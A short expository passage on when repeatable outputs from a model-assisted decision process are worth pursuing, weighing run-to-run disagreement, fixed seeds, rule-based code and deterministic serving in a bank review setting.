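In the hard-to-check cases, disagreement between runs is useful. If some runs recommend paying for the disputed hours and others recommend a query, the reviewer learns that the decision is close. A fixed seed would produce the same recommendation every time and hide the disagreement.

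Repeatability is worth pursuing when someone will rerun a decision and act on any mismatch, as Khatchadourian's examiner would, or when a developer needs to reproduce a fault. If a complete rule can settle the decision, ordinary code is the better way to make it repeatable, because people can also use the rule to explain the result. If the decision needs a model's judgment, deterministic serving can make it repeatable, but the bank would first have to show that the model is accurate enough, since a rerun would reproduce its mistakes too.
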